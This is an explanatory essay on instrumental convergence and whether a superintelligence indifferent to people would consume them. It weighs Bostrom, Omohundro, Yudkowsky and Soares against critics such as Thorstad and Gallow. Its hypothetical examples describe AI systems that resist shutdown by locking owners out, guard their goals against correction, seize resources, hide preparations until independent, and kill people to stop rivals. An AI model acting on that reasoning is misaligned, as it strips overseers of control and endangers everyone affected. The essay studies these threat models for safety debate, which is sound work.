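# Instrumental convergence and resource acquisition: would a superintelligence consume humans?

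## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss it mainly because it bears on superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Such a system might have almost any final goal, and more matter, energy and time would probably help it achieve that goal.

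People are made of matter, and they live on energy that has other uses. Must a superintelligence then use people up, as it would use iron ore or sunlight? The worry is easy to understand if the machine has no interest in human beings. More surprisingly, the same reasoning seems to apply to a machine whose purpose is to serve them, since an AI that wanted to end disease or hunger would also do better with more resources.

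An AI could consume humans directly, by taking their bodies apart for material, or indirectly, by using up what they need to live. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI that enclosed or dismantled the sun for its energy would freeze life on Earth without touching anyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks that if an all-powerful AI had no motive to keep people alive, they would probably die as a by-product of its industrial growth. People could also survive an AI's seizure of power but have no say in what came after, an outcome that Greenblatt thinks is much more likely than extinction and still very bad.

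### Agents, goals and utility

The argument is about artificial agents, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes very roughly as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A woman is a goal-directed agent in the same sense when she sets off for the airport because she wants to be in San Francisco tonight and believes that a flight leaves at noon. A thermometer is not an agent, because it registers the temperature but does nothing about it. In Tarsney's view, a language model that only answers questions is barely an agent, but it becomes part of one when software lets it make a plan, carry it out and adjust to the results.

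Suppose a woman is flying to see her sister. Seeing her sister is a final goal, something she wants for its own sake. The plane ticket is an instrumental goal, which she wants only because it gets her there. If a friend offered to drive her, she would no longer want the ticket. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have an inborn drive to buy tickets. Similarly, the claim that an AI would gather resources does not assume that anyone programmed greed into it, though it is commonly misread that way.

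To make such claims exact, writers on the subject usually give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Take a man on his way to a job interview. He might assign 1 to arriving on time, 0.5 to arriving late and 0 to missing it. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total:

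EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

If the fast train has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of not running, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The slow bus always arrives late, which is worth 0.5, so he takes the train. If the train ran on only four days in ten, its expected utility would fall to 0.4 and he would take the bus.

An expected-utility maximiser need not be selfish. A nurse who cared only about her patients could be one, and so could a miser. Tarsney notes that the assumption that an agent maximises expected utility concerns how it pursues its ends and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, but he concedes that the assumption is strong. Humans fit it badly. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people have competing drives and ideals, and often no identifiable top goal. Whether advanced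 AI systems will fit it better is an open question, and much of the theory describes an idealised agent that nobody has built.

In that paper, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. Neither does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely connected to count as a single intellect, and one cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community.

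### Paperclips and the two theses

The best-known example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the system turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He chose a pointless goal so that it could stand for any goal that leaves people out. In later work he used counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi for the same purpose.

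The example rests on two theses, which Bostrom (2012) named and stated together in *The Superintelligent Will*. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to drivers bound for a hundred different towns, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not fix what it ultimately wants, so that a mind of nearly any ability could, in principle, have nearly any final goal.

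Both theses are more limited than their reputation suggests. Instrumental convergence applies to most goals by default, but Arbital explicitly allows for exceptions, such as an agent with a small, bounded task and a built-in aversion to side effects, which might acquire only the minimum it needed. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not a prediction that anyone will build a bad one. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* includes both "AIs that make paperclips" and "AIs that are nice" among the possible designs.

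Much also depends on the meaning of "intelligence". Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His earlier definition of superintelligence had included general wisdom, which in ordinary speech covers knowing what is worth wanting. Part of the dispute over orthogonality is whether a system could have superhuman planning skill without that wisdom.

### Competence and benevolence

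Competence is the ability to achieve one's aims, and benevolence is wanting people's good for its own sake. A skilled burglar is competent at his trade but has no benevolence towards the people he robs. A passer-by who drags an injured motorcyclist off the road to help him, and damages his spine in doing so, is benevolent but not competent. The paperclip maximiser resembles the burglar, except that it wants what its victims own for different reasons than they do.

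A task that people approve of is easily mistaken for benevolence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence receives the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because trials on the whole of humanity are the fastest route to a cure. People asked for the cure, and the machine is superbly competent at finding one. The patients, however, appear nowhere in what it wants. (Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would take its instructions so crudely, and that doubt is a large part of his case.)

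Helpful behaviour can mislead in the same way. A shopkeeper may be charming to customers only to win their business. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which finds that promoting human welfare is, for a time, the best way to do so. It would behave well as long as that held. Once it predicted that it could calculate more digits in a world without people, its behaviour would change, even though its goal had stayed the same.

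### Indifference, slight care and service

These terms let us distinguish three kinds of AI that discussions often treat as one. A rough parallel is a person arriving with a chainsaw at a wood where birds are nesting.

An indifferent AI has a final goal that gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. It is like a builder who fells trees because he needs the land, and who neither likes nor dislikes the birds that live in them. People can still matter to an indifferent AI as obstacles, tools or supplies. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be potential threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". By this definition, Russell's cancer-curing machine is an indifferent AI, even though its makers meant it to help.

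An AI that cares slightly about people gives them a small weight but mostly wants other things. A builder who is mildly fond of birds will leave a few trees standing if that delays him by an afternoon, but not if it means giving up the house. What happens to people under such an AI depends on how much it cares and on the share of all reachable resources it would give up by leaving them alive. Greenblatt estimates that share at well under one billionth, in which case very little care might be enough. The outcome also depends on what the AI cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's supplement, that an AI with a taste for preserving humanity might first edit people to suit its other tastes, much as a human nature-lover might edit parasites out of the wild. Such an AI could keep alive something that present-day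 people would hardly recognise as themselves.

An AI that serves people has their good, or the fulfilment of their wishes, as its final goal. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal was to serve humanity, with no desire to rebel, and he described it in the same paragraph as the paperclip maker. Such an AI has the same instrumental reason as the paperclip maximiser to gather matter and energy. Arbital argues that benevolent superintelligences with slightly more resources could build a slightly larger civilisation whose members lived slightly longer. In the chainsaw example, the person is now the warden of a bird reserve, who also fells timber and wants more land, more fencing and a bigger budget for the sake of the birds. But using people up would destroy what the AI was gathering resources for, just as selling the birds to pay for the fence would defeat the warden's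 purpose.

That answer depends on the AI's goal. Bostrom warned that an AI might serve only its creators, or bring about a false utopia that had lost something essential to human life. Serving the people now alive also differs from maximizing human happiness. An AI with the second goal might replace the present population with happier people if that were a better use of the same materials. It would then be consuming humans while serving human ends in one sense of the phrase.

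Arguments about one kind of AI do not necessarily apply to another. Soares's post was about an AI that was completely indifferent to people. He said in it that an AI which cared about people, and preferred having them around to anything it could make from their atoms, "won't kill you". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that leaving people alive would take so few resources that the real dispute was whether an AI would care about them even a tiny amount. Soares answered that this was a separate question, which he had not tried to settle. The two do disagree, since Soares thinks even slight care is very hard to instil, but they spent much of the exchange establishing which kind of AI they were discussing.

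### Four positions

There are four main positions on these cases, and one person can consistently hold more than one of them. The first, held by Omohundro (in *The Basic AI Drives*, 2008), Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, is that an AI indifferent to people would by default have reason to take everything within reach. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would kill people. Second, the philosophers David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow, the latter in a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, deny that existing arguments establish this, since a person can find money useful for nearly everything and still not rob a bank. Third, Christiano and Greenblatt accept that a misaligned AI might well take power, but think there is a substantial chance that it would let people live, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. Yudkowsky agreed in a question-and-answer session for the Bankless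 podcast that a very tiny fraction of care would be enough, but said that building an AI with that fraction is "basically the same problem as 100% caring". Fourth, Bostrom's 2003 paper and Arbital's entry on convergence support the view that an AI with the right final goal would gather resources on a vast scale and use them to benefit people. Soares accepts this too, but thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI such a goal.

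## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would use everything, people included

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked an audience of AI researchers to imagine a chess robot. Its only goal is to win as many games as it can, and nobody has built any hostility to people into it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of that lecture, predicted that a sufficiently powerful robot of this kind would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis four years later, and Yudkowsky and Soares used it to argue that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. In outline, the argument runs like this:

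1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, and developers using present methods cannot reliably choose which.
2. For almost any final goal, an AI will achieve more if it survives, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. A capable AI notices such advantages and acts on them, unless something it values counts against doing so.
4. People's bodies and surroundings contain matter and energy that the AI could use, and people might interfere with its plans.
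5. The AI gives no weight to what happens to people.
6. The AI is powerful enough to take what people have at little cost to itself.
7. Therefore it takes everything within reach, including what people need to live, and they die.

Omohundro and Bostrom did most of the research on what helps an agent reach its goals. Neither thought it inevitable that a superintelligence would use everything, including people. Omohundro wanted designers to write concern for others into an AI's utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic because they think current researchers can hardly predict or shape what a superintelligence would want.

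### Why survival, fixed goals and resources help

Omohundro called the behaviours he predicted "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge, and people can do things, such as filing tax returns, without one.

The chess robot has a similar reason to protect its own survival. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 games over its working life, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. Its expected total is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 games. If locking the owner out removed the risk and meant winning only 50 fewer games, the total would rise to 9,950, so the robot locks the owner out. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an owner who is sure to keep trying gives the robot a reason to stop him permanently, and that nothing in a utility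 function that counts only chess wins "gives a negative weight to murder". The robot needs a goal that extends into the future, but it doesn't need to fear death. Bostrom adds that a program able to copy itself might care very little about any single copy.

An agent also has reason to keep its present goal, because a future self with a different goal would work for something else. If an engineer tried to make the chess robot play checkers as well, the robot would resist because it would then play less chess. Omohundro's starker example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. An agent might sometimes accept a change, however. Bostrom notes that it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Omohundro thinks that an AI facing destruction might accept partly altered goals in order to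 survive. In general, though, an AI that did not care about people would have a reason to prevent anyone from making it care.

Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). The chess robot could use more computing power to search further ahead and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a motive to act quickly, because it can use resources for longer if it acquires them early, and they cannot then go to anyone else.

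People usually stop short of this. Bostrom observes that much of what people accumulate is for status, friends and mates, but he thinks it would be a mistake to infer that an AI without a social life would be content with a modest computer. His reason involves the two remaining convergent goals on his list, better thinking and better technology. The value of a resource depends on what its owner can do with it. A medieval king had no use for the uranium under his land, but an AI with mature technology could use almost any matter to make computers, factories, defences or spare copies of itself.

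Technology would also make distant resources easy to acquire. Bostrom imagines spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. The AI would need to build only one successful probe, whose descendants could settle much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to guard the planet and work out how best to run it.

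Bostrom concludes cautiously that such an agent would have a reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. He does not explain step by step what would happen to people.

### Fuel, sunlight and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives three ways an AI's general interest in resources and security could lead to human deaths. The first is that the AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the sum, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. The AI could collect this energy only once, and the amount is small compared with the Sun's output. He thinks an AI would still want it because the universe is expanding, which keeps carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of any spacecraft. With the extra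 energy, the AI could launch its probes slightly sooner and reach galaxies it would otherwise lose.

The AI could also kill people by taking their sunlight. It might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, to capture all of the Sun's energy, and Earth would freeze. Christiano, replying in the comments, thought the by-products of very rapid industrial growth were a more plausible danger than the shell, because they could wreck Earth's climate.

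In the third route, which doesn't depend on scarcity, the AI kills people to prevent rivals. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first for everything it wants. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them all for ever, particularly when some would try to outwit the surveillance. This is the weakest of the three arguments for killing people, since an AI could confiscate computer chips and leave their owners alive. Another commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would need little energy compared with what a human body uses. In their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AI's aim as removing humanity's ability to create rivals, or becoming so strong that no rival could trouble it.

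Soares argues that an AI does not have to choose between energy sources and would have reason to use any that yields more energy than it takes to extract. He is answering the common objection that a sensible AI would go to the Sun and ignore the biosphere, because the Sun holds vastly more energy than everything alive on Earth. A farmer with a thousand acres of wheat and one apple tree would still pick the apples, unless picking them cost more than they would sell for or he liked having them on the tree.

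### The reply that space is big

Some people who favour rapid AI development make a related claim: the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky answered it in a series of posts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He began by granting that sparing Earth would be cheap. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers a tiny part of the sky:

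(Earth's radius ÷ (2 × distance from the Sun))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would therefore give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his fortune is $77.18. He would never notice losing that amount, but a stranger who asked him for it could not expect to receive it merely because he is rich.

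Yudkowsky said he was not accusing Arnault of meanness. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit, but in Yudkowsky's view, whether he would do so depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion things he might spend it on. Similarly, an AI with no wish to preserve Earth would have no reason to leave the hole facing Earth, however small the hole was.

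An AI that did want people alive, however, would need little of the solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The universe is so large that an AI would give up very little by leaving people what they need, but it would still have to be willing to do so.

### Trade with a stronger party

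An indifferent AI might still let people live if they had something to sell. Sceptics often answer that humans do not trade with ants, because humans can walk over them. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that the obstacle is communication, since people cannot tell ants what to do or promise them payment. A colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in sugar, far less than a human cleaner charges, and nobody can get that work by stealing from ants or stamping on them. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle. Even a crude offer such as "move over there and we won't kill you" could leave both sides better off.

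The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to support her. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
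|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs. To make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns alone, it spends 18 hours on the hot dogs and 8 on the buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. Suppose Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them in 45 hours. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each country has the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted. Sylvania has saved five hours and Freedonia one.

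Yudkowsky accepts all of this but objects that the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will continue to exist and keep their land. Freedonia gains one hour from trading with them. If it could instead save five hours by seizing their fields, and the invasion took two hours, it would gain three hours instead of one, so it would invade. The Sylvanians' skill with hot dogs is worth something to Freedonia, but it would gain more from having their land without them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the horses that went to glue factories after the car arrived, which could still pull carts but no longer earned enough to cover their hay.

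People might fail to earn a living even if nobody invaded. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), points out that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from working but puts no lower limit on the wage. Suppose an AI can do a bookkeeper's job for ten cents an hour in electricity and hardware. No employer needs to pay a human bookkeeper more than that, so she would earn something by working but not enough to buy food. Food might also become more expensive, because AIs would bid up the price of farmland to use it for their computers. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and wages converge on the value of the computing resources needed to do the same job. That value need not be low while computers are scarce, so the result does not by itself imply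 poverty.

Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity, so he did not conclude that they would starve. But dividends would support people without jobs only as long as others honoured their ownership of the shares.

Soares adds that an AI might not need human partners. People keep cows partly because they don't know how to rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful to them. A sufficiently advanced AI would know how to do that to a person, and might build a better trading partner, or a machine that did the work without asking for payment. Grace partly agrees. She expects people eventually to be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. But she doubts this will happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, which would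 leave a period when people still had something to offer.

### The price of taking things

Whether Freedonia invades depends on how much work the invasion takes. If Sylvania had an army, and conquest took ten hours of work instead of two, Freedonia would lose more than it gained and would keep buying hot dogs. Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, whose land Europeans took instead of leaving it to them and trading. Economists have studied that case in some detail.

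In a 1994 article summarised in ICLE's *Raid or Trade?*, Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found that the United States and Native American tribes often signed treaties and seldom fought until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way to settle disputes. In their model, as The American Conservative explains it, each side weighs the losses and effort of fighting against those of bargaining. Better weapons make fighting easier, while clear land rights that other tribes recognise make bargaining easier. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* links the change to the standing army set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia.

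The timing is suggestive, although the settler population and its demand for land were growing over the same period. The history partly supports both sides of the argument, since Europeans traded peacefully for decades with people whose land they wanted, and stopped when force became easy to use. Force could also matter when a treaty was signed, because the weaker party might accept a low price to avoid a fight. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) investigated the effect of force on the terms of such treaties.

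Law can deter seizure in other ways. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make a long series of small bargains, each worth more to both sides than a war. Guive Assadi thinks this protection could last even after human labour stops being useful, as he explains in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs hold their own wealth through a general system of property, robbing humans weakens that system and gives each AI reason to fear being robbed next. He defended the proposal in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), but he accepts that some goals would lead an AI to revolt whatever rights it had.

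This is a better objection than the appeal to comparative advantage, because it gives even an indifferent AI a reason to leave people's property alone. Its weak point is the assumption that AIs could not rob humans without endangering each other. The United States protected its citizens' farms while it took the tribes' land, and the farmers did not generally conclude that they would be next. AIs might draw a similar line between their own property and everyone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that if superintelligences in a balance of power had agreed on how to divide the available resources, they would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

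Rival AIs might make things worse for people. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI with no competitors loses very little by delaying its growth by a few days to keep Earth habitable. In a war, that delay could determine which side gets the larger share of everything, and each side might take whatever it could from people to win.

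Omohundro, who started the argument, also wanted institutions like laws and police to constrain AIs, alongside cooperative goals. He compared his chess robot to a human sociopath, and noted that laws and police usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. But human sociopaths are no stronger than the police, and the law would deter a superintelligence only if someone could still enforce it.

### Indifference, open-ended goals and overwhelming power

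The conclusion holds only for an AI that is totally indifferent to people. Arnault would pay $77 for anything he wanted even slightly more than the money, and an AI would likewise give up a little sunlight for anything it valued slightly more.

The argument also requires the AI's goal to be open-ended, so that more resources always help. It would not apply to an "easygoing" AI that wanted only to run a small greenhouse. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI built with current methods to have many strange preferences, and Yudkowsky points out that only one of them has to be open-ended. If an AI could satisfy ninety-nine of its hundred preferences with few resources, but more energy always helped it satisfy the hundredth, it would still have a reason to use the Sun's energy.

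Finally, the AI must be overwhelmingly powerful. Bostrom makes his strongest claims about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, and admits that rivals complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. A weaker AI would depend on people for its electricity and chips, so it would have good reason to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would behave well only until it had its own factories and power supplies, and would hide its preparations in the meantime.

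Soares's routes to extinction also require different amounts of power. An AI has the most reason to kill people as a threat while they can still switch it off or build a competitor that might defeat it. An AI that can enclose the Sun has much less to fear from them, so if it killed them, it would be mainly for the resources they use.

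## The case that finding resources useful does not mean seizing them

Several philosophers think that the argument for catastrophe moves too quickly from what would be useful to an AI to what the AI would do. Thorstad finds this jump in Bostrom's own definition of instrumental convergence, which begins with things that would help an agent and ends with things that agents are likely to pursue. He separates the two claims and adds a third, which he thinks any prediction of disaster needs:

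- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as resources, would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. So even if Goal Realization is true of money, we can't infer from it what he will do to get money.

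Goal Pursuit does not show that an agent would seize resources either. Nearly everyone pursues money, including Thorstad, who hopes his employer will pay him every month. Far fewer people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. He thinks people refrain partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find world domination unappealing.

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) gives a non-moral reason for restraint. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks in acquiring resources. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the AI's desires.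 This goes too far, because delay and a high risk of failure get in the way of nearly any goal, and a more capable agent faces less of both. An AI that could make a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up much less by trying than Gallow would.

### How badly an AI's goals would have to go wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows how to give an AI human scruples, so its goals will be misaligned, meaning they will differ from what people intended or would want. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

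He describes two ways misalignment could be bad enough. An AI might see far less wrong with disempowering people than it should (catastrophic underweighting), or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm to people (rapid swamping). Suppose an AI scores the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000 and every star it puts to use at +1. If it could get a galaxy of 100 billion stars only by disempowering people, it would disempower them, even though it counts that as a loss.

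Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. He points out that no known example involves an error nearly as large as a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. But such experiments are weak evidence for either side, because the key collector's world contained no people and its behaviour doesn't show how it would have weighed their interests against keys.

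### An AI with randomly drawn desires

Bostrom's argument is supposed to work even if we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants. Gallow tests the argument by imagining a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, drawing its desires at random, and asking what it would probably do.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and Sia's desires give each world W a score, D(W). He makes three assumptions about the scores. First, before the scores are drawn, every world has the same expected score. Second, each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected score as below it. Third, knowing one world's score does not help predict another's.

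Now give Sia a choice between two acts, A and B. It prefers A if this difference is positive:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (P(W | A) − P(W | B)) × D(W)

The probabilities for each act add up to 1, so the average score cancels out. The remainder is as likely to be negative as positive, so Sia has an even chance of preferring A, whatever A and B are. This holds even if A is staying switched on and B is shutting down for good, because Sia's desires cover worlds in which it no longer exists, and it might prefer those. Gallow therefore gives survival no better than even odds, and he concludes the same about gathering resources, improving technology and becoming more intelligent.

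With three or more options, or a series of choices, some biases do appear. Sia leans slightly towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the scores are drawn at random from a bell curve. The expected utility of an act with a certain outcome is a single score, while that of an act that depends on a coin toss is the average of two scores, which varies less from draw to draw. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. Gallow sees no reason for this to favour gathering resources, and thinks it might count against new technology, whose effects are hard to predict.

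A second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose somebody is going to offer Sia tea or coffee. Beforehand, Sia can rewrite its desires so that it is certain to choose tea. There are three worlds it could end up in:

| What Sia does | What it drinks | Score in one random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its desires | Tea | 3 |
| Keeps its desires | Coffee | 8 |
| Changes its desires | Tea | 5 |

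In this draw Sia keeps its desires, because it will then choose coffee and get 8 instead of 5. It would change them only if the bottom row had the highest score. If all three scores come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow expects the same effect in many other decisions, and considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

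Sia also leans towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, a game might offer Sia ten prizes, one a day, and end as soon as Sia takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow argues that Sia would not necessarily protect its life, even though dying would end its ability to make choices. His example is a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it and otherwise leads to another round. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with pulling the trigger, so if Sia's desires are random, it will probably pull the trigger.

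### Whether the random model is a fair test

A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft objected that most agents with random desires would gain technology and resources early, because these would give them more control over the world later. Gallow answered that there are more plans that begin by gaining power, but they are also less predictable, and he had no idea which of these two effects would be stronger.

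The commenter replied that Gallow's even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to reach its favourite house on a long road. On foot it can reach the first 10 houses. If it spends a minute fetching a bicycle, it can reach the first 90. The plans "walk to house 3" and "cycle to house 70" are equally likely to suit a robot with a random favourite. But 80 of those 90 houses are too far to walk to, so if its favourite is among the 90, there is an eight in nine chance that it needs to fetch the bicycle first.

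The commenter also suggested a world in which every action has a known effect, so that unpredictability could not count against taking the bicycle. This reply succeeds because most agents should get some resources first where those resources reliably let them reach many more outcomes. Gallow's own bias towards later choices supports the same conclusion. But the reply supports only Goal Pursuit, since the robot needs just one of the town's bicycles.

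The assumption that the scores are independent is also hard to accept. Omohundro's chess robot would like a future with 9,999 wins almost as much as one with 10,000, but in Gallow's model a high score for one does not make a high score for the other any more likely. Staying alive helps the robot because it likes a great many similar futures, nearly all of which require it to go on playing. Gallow has shown that survival has no special appeal across all the desires an agent could conceivably have, but most of those desires follow no pattern, and survival could still appeal to nearly every agent whose goals a person would recognise as goals.

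Training does not pick goals at random either. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone could swap those numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the reversed values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to want to harm her.

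Gallow acknowledges that training an AI for a task may well make it want to do that task. He assumed random desires only because Bostrom's argument seemed to require them, so this point doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his even odds are not a forecast. Training might make an AI kinder than one with random desires, or more inclined to seek resources if developers reward it for finishing long and difficult projects. Gallow concludes that researchers need to find out what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

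### More likely than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella promotes staying dry if it makes staying dry more likely, but "more likely" requires a comparison. Comparing the action with not doing it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a man will get a job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head then makes no difference to his chances, even though it guarantees him the job. Sharadin instead compares an action with a named alternative. Writing to the head promotes getting the job when compared with writing to nobody, but not when compared with writing to the dean.

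A harmless claim about what someone has reason to do can sound alarming if it leaves out the alternative. Sharadin imagines Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals are, if the alternative is to cook and eat poison. This is no reason to avoid Brett, because he will almost never face that choice.

Nearly any agent would do better by seeking extreme resources than by seeking none, but an AI will rarely have only those two options. People could ensure a moderate option by guaranteeing every AI a moderate income. AI would be dangerous if nearly any goal gave it reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with extreme wealth.

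Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Counting one more grain of sand does this for the goal of counting them all, but owning a mountain of gold does not. On this view alone, buying a plane ticket would not promote a woman's goal of seeing her sister. Sharadin notes that supporters usually also count actions that make achieving the goal more likely, which raises the question of alternatives again.

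Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which a million more computers would always be useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that having vast resources is different from pursuing them, because the pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways. For example, he would like to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

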